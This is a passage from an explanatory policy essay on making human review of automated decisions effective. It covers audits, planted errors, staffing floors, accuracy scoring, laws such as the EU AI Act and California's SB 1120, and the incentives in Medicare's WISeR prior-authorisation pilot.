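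A tool can also change after the audit. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 to 87.1 percent. Both versions gave it to about 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. The update seems to be an improvement, but under MASAI's rules it would also change which women get a second reader, so the trial's results don't automatically apply to it.

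Ruth's agency could change its software too, or an employer could change its payroll system. Suppose the agency audits 300 recommended stops each January, and an update in February makes 5 percent of new recommended stops wrong. The next audit is eleven months away. If the agency instead checked six cases a week, about the same amount of work over a year, it would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of the new errors within nine weeks of the update.

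## Rules and incentives that keep review effective

An audit that finds a new error within nine weeks protects the next claimant only if somebody has the incentive, time and authority to act on it. Remedies for weak review change one of four things: what an error costs the organisation, how likely a reviewer is to catch it, how strong the pressure is to cut review, or how managers measure good work.

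| What the remedy changes | Examples | How to meet it only on paper | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own loss | Fines, refunds, fees for appeals | Add a reviewer who signs everything | No measurement of reviews before and after |
| The reviewer's chance of catching an error | Time, information, authority, planted errors | Plant errors that anyone would spot | Laboratory experiments |
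| The pressure to cut | Staffing floors, a separate budget | Give reviewers other work as well | Hospital nursing |
| The measure | Scores for audited accuracy | Show auditors only what the reviewer saw | A flight simulator and road building |

### Making errors more expensive

Only one claimant in ten appealed, so a wrongly stopped benefit cost Ruth's agency just £10 on average, and the agency had no financial reason to pay £8 to review a recommended stop. If an outside ombudsman also charged the agency £650 per appeal, whoever won, a wrong stop would cost it £75 on average, and reviewing a recommended stop would save it about £40. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges financial firms roughly £650 for each complaint beyond a free allowance.

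Nine out of ten errors never come to light, so each appealed error would have to cost the agency £3,000 to make it bear the full £300 that Ruth loses. This follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that the less likely an offence is to be detected, the larger the penalty has to be. Refunds alone are a much weaker incentive, because the agency keeps the money of claimants who don't appeal.

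Charging an agency for every appeal gives it a reason to make appealing harder. In 2011 the UK's Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council proposed charging departments according to the appeals they lost, so that an agency would at least not pay when it had decided correctly. Neither charge gives the manager who cut the review more reason to restore it unless the money comes out of that manager's budget.

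In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, and the fine equals 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026). Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It also said it had ended the practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human reviews, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

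The fine therefore can't have caused Uber to stop, although the drivers' complaint and lawsuits may have. Other companies will notice the size of the fine, but the cheapest way to avoid one for deciding without a human is to hire someone who reviews decisions in name only. Fines can improve reviews only if regulators ask what the reviewer did, as the Amsterdam court did in the earlier Uber case.

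### Giving the reviewer a better chance

More time helps only if the reviewer has something useful to do with it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who were given advice with an explanation straight away. But participants disliked the designs that helped most, so a hurried caseworker might enter any answer just to see the recommendation.

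A manual can give caseworkers the authority to reject automated recommendations, but it is hard to tell from the manual whether they have that authority in practice. An inspector could check by following twenty cases in which caseworkers rejected a recommendation and recording whether the claimant kept her money, how long it took and whether a manager objected.

Planted errors directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. They may also help reviewers catch more, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. A follow-up study in 2007 found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback,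 reduced misses when targets became rare again.

An agency could plant two errors a day among the automated decisions a caseworker reviews. This would give her a reason to keep looking even when real errors are rare, and the agency could tell her the same afternoon if she missed a planted one.

If a team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 90 percent. If each caseworker is given five planted errors, about a quarter of those who normally catch 80 percent would catch three or fewer. The agency can use such a test to judge its review process, but disciplining a caseworker over one bad month would be unfair.

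Planted errors also reveal only weaknesses that somebody has thought of. An agency that didn't know a moved payday could cause an error wouldn't plant that error, so it should copy real errors from appeals and audits. Nobody seems to have published a trial of planted errors among people who review benefit or insurance decisions.

### Protecting the reviewers' time

A staffing floor sets a minimum number of reviewers for a given volume of decisions. If a rule limited each caseworker in Ruth's agency to 30 recommendations a day, a manager who extended the tool to more benefits could no longer handle the added cases by letting caseworkers rush.

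The best evidence for minimum staffing rules comes from nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in some hospital wards. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals subject to the ratios with 28 that weren't. Readmissions rose in the comparison hospitals but not in those with the ratios, and the researchers estimated that the avoided costs were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and nurses do much more than check recommendations, so the results may not apply to people who review automated decisions. An agency could also employ the minimum number of reviewers but have them answer phones, so the rule would have to count hours spent on reviews.

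If review had its own budget, a manager who promised savings could not find them by cutting review. The Royal Commission's proposal to disclose the assumptions behind savings forecasts would take effect earlier, before the savings are included in the budget. Such forecasts are still common. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). If a forecast also listed the planned hours of review and the expected number of wrong accusations, finance staff could see whether the saving depended on skipping checks. Neither separate budgets nor disclosure of assumptions has been tested on automated decisions.

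### Scoring reviewers on accuracy

If the agency scored a caseworker on random audits instead of closed cases, she would lose points for approving a wrong stop and for rejecting a correct one, so neither always agreeing nor disagreeing at random would help her score.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students in a flight simulator made fewer errors of automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Benjamin Olken's 2007 experiment on road building in over 600 Indonesian villages found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Neither study shows how a caseworker would respond to such checks over several years.

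The score is reliable only if the auditor judges the case independently. If he sees the tool's summary but not the payslips, he will mark the caseworker's approval of Ruth's case as correct. He should have the full file and reach his own decision before he sees the tool's recommendation or the caseworker's answer.

### What the law requires

Most laws on automated decisions focus on the reviewer's presence or authority. They differ on whether a person must decide each case and whether that person must be able to overrule the system.

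| Rule | Must a person decide each case? | Must she be able to decide otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, except to confirm some biometric identifications | Yes |
| UK data law since February 2026 | Usually not, but people can ask for human intervention | Yes, under draft guidance, if the decision is to count as human |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | Implied, because a clinician must make the decision |
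| Arizona's HB 2175 | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | Yes, using independent medical judgement |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | Implied, because the decision must rest on the patient's circumstances |
| Australia | No general rule yet | No general rule yet |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

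The Act also leaves a gap that matters for benefits, because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. The calendar-month rule that affected Ruth would probably fall outside the definition, and Robodebt's averaging might too.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions that significantly affect people and now permits them subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

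Under these rules, Ruth's agency could generally let its software stop a benefit without a caseworker if it had a legal basis and offered the safeguards. Claimants would then have to rely on challenging the decision after losing the benefit, rather than on a review beforehand, and in the running example only one in ten makes a challenge. But the agency would also have one less reason to conduct nominal reviews, because it would no longer need a signature to avoid a ban.

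The ICO's draft guidance says that an organisation should record how a person was involved in a decision, and that designing the system doesn't count as involvement. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified clinician must decide after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The software may not rely only on data about groups. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A 2025 Texas law goes further and bars the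 use of software to make any part of an adverse decision. These state laws generally don't reach Medicare or plans that employers fund themselves.

Federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. CMS said in February 2024 guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to assist with decisions but may not end post-acute care solely because the algorithm predicted an end date. If staff followed that guidance, a naviHealth case manager could still see the predicted date, but the insurer would need evidence about the individual patient before it stopped paying.

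In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions that would include clear ways to seek review and independent scrutiny of the software's rules. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially contributes to significant decisions. This may help people ask questions, but it doesn't give anyone the power to change a decision.

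None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case or requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### How Medicare pays WISeR's vendors

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model combines a required human reviewer with a strong financial incentive. CMS began this six-year pilot in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. One technology company in each state reviews requests for selected services, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. If a doctor doesn't request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

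CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives the formula for each refusal that qualifies:

payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q.

B is the average amount Medicare pays for the service in the region. D is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is included because the company didn't produce that saving. Q depends on the company's quality score. The table assumes a $5,000 procedure and a D of 3 percent.

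| Quality score | Q | Payment for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $1,213 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $1,152 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $1,091 |

A company earns nothing for an approval. The lowest quality score cuts its payments by a tenth, but it could recover that money by issuing about 11 percent more qualifying refusals.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician. The company gets at most one payment per request, however often doctors resubmit it, and bears the cost of handling each resubmission. It loses the payment if it later approves the request within 120 days or if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

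These safeguards are stronger than a signature requirement, but most of them depend on someone persisting. Suppose handling a resubmission costs the company $100 and it approves every wrongly refused request that is resubmitted. If doctors resubmit half of these requests, the company gains about $556 per wrong refusal on average. It would lose money only if they resubmitted more than 92 percent. A formal appeal is harder than resubmitting, because the doctor must first perform the procedure, bill Medicare and have the claim denied.

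Much therefore depends on the audits. If CMS audits a random sample of refusals and removes companies that often refuse wrongly, the risk of losing the contract could outweigh $556. It won't if the audits mainly check that a clinician signed.

WISeR also exempts providers from review for at least a year if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have a 90 percent approval rate. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. This saves time for doctors who follow the rules, but the company reviewing the requests determines the approval rate, and doctors it exempts no longer generate payments for it.

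### The arguments over WISeR

The government has a serious case for requiring prior approval of some services. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more, and an advisory commission estimated that the program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure people. CMS reports that half-yearly spending fell from $51 million to $35 million after approval was required for five outpatient procedures. An evaluation of a similar rule for ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths (CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025)). For WISeR, CMS chose services that already had coverage rules and tried to exclude care that can't safely wait.

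Skin substitutes are the clearest target for review. They accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024, and the average price per service had risen about ninefold in five years, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But much of the problem is the price, which CMS can cut without reviewing patients' files.

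Critics object that the clinicians who are supposed to check refusals work for companies with a financial interest in refusing. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they also doubt busy clinicians will resist automation bias. CMS could instead pay the companies the same fee for every approval or refusal and deduct money when audits find errors of either kind. It would then have to pay even if the programme saved nothing, a risk that the companies bear under WISeR.

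WISeR had a difficult start. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one spinal injection because he learned at the clinic that he now needed approval (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, said it aimed to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. In Texas, officials estimated that 62 percent of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other requests deserved approval.

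CMS used its powers to order Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its slow decisions, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports. Documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that in the first three months CMS sent questions or requests for such plans to at least four of the six companies. Those requests concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication. Doctors notice and complain about all of these, but a wrong refusal is much less likely to draw attention if the patient accepts it.

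### Fewer procedures in the first six months

The first independent results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the program's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services covered by WISeR fell by 19.5 percent. TechTarget reports that services without the new requirement showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines.

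Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may also have stopped proposing a treatment because the paperwork took too long, and refusal statistics don't include those patients. To learn whether the missing care was necessary, CMS would need independent doctors to examine a random sample of refused requests, and researchers to follow similar patients in states with and without WISeR. CMS has said it may track later surgery, new prescriptions for pain medication, emergency visits and deaths. If spending falls and these outcomes stay the same, CMS will have a much stronger case.

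### The cost of more checking

WISeR also shows how review can burden people outside the organisation. CMS expects a decision within three days, but an executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks. Doctors in Washington said they spent more time and money getting approval for procedures they could previously schedule immediately (Fu, in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). A full account of the programme's savings would have to subtract this extra work and the harm caused by delays.

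More rules can also produce more signatures without more checking. In a UK government survey cited by the ICO, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 percent reported no oversight. Ruth's agency could truthfully have said it checked outputs too, even though its caseworkers spent three minutes on each case. A regulator would learn more by asking what share of planted errors the caseworkers caught, provided that someone outside the agency chose the errors.
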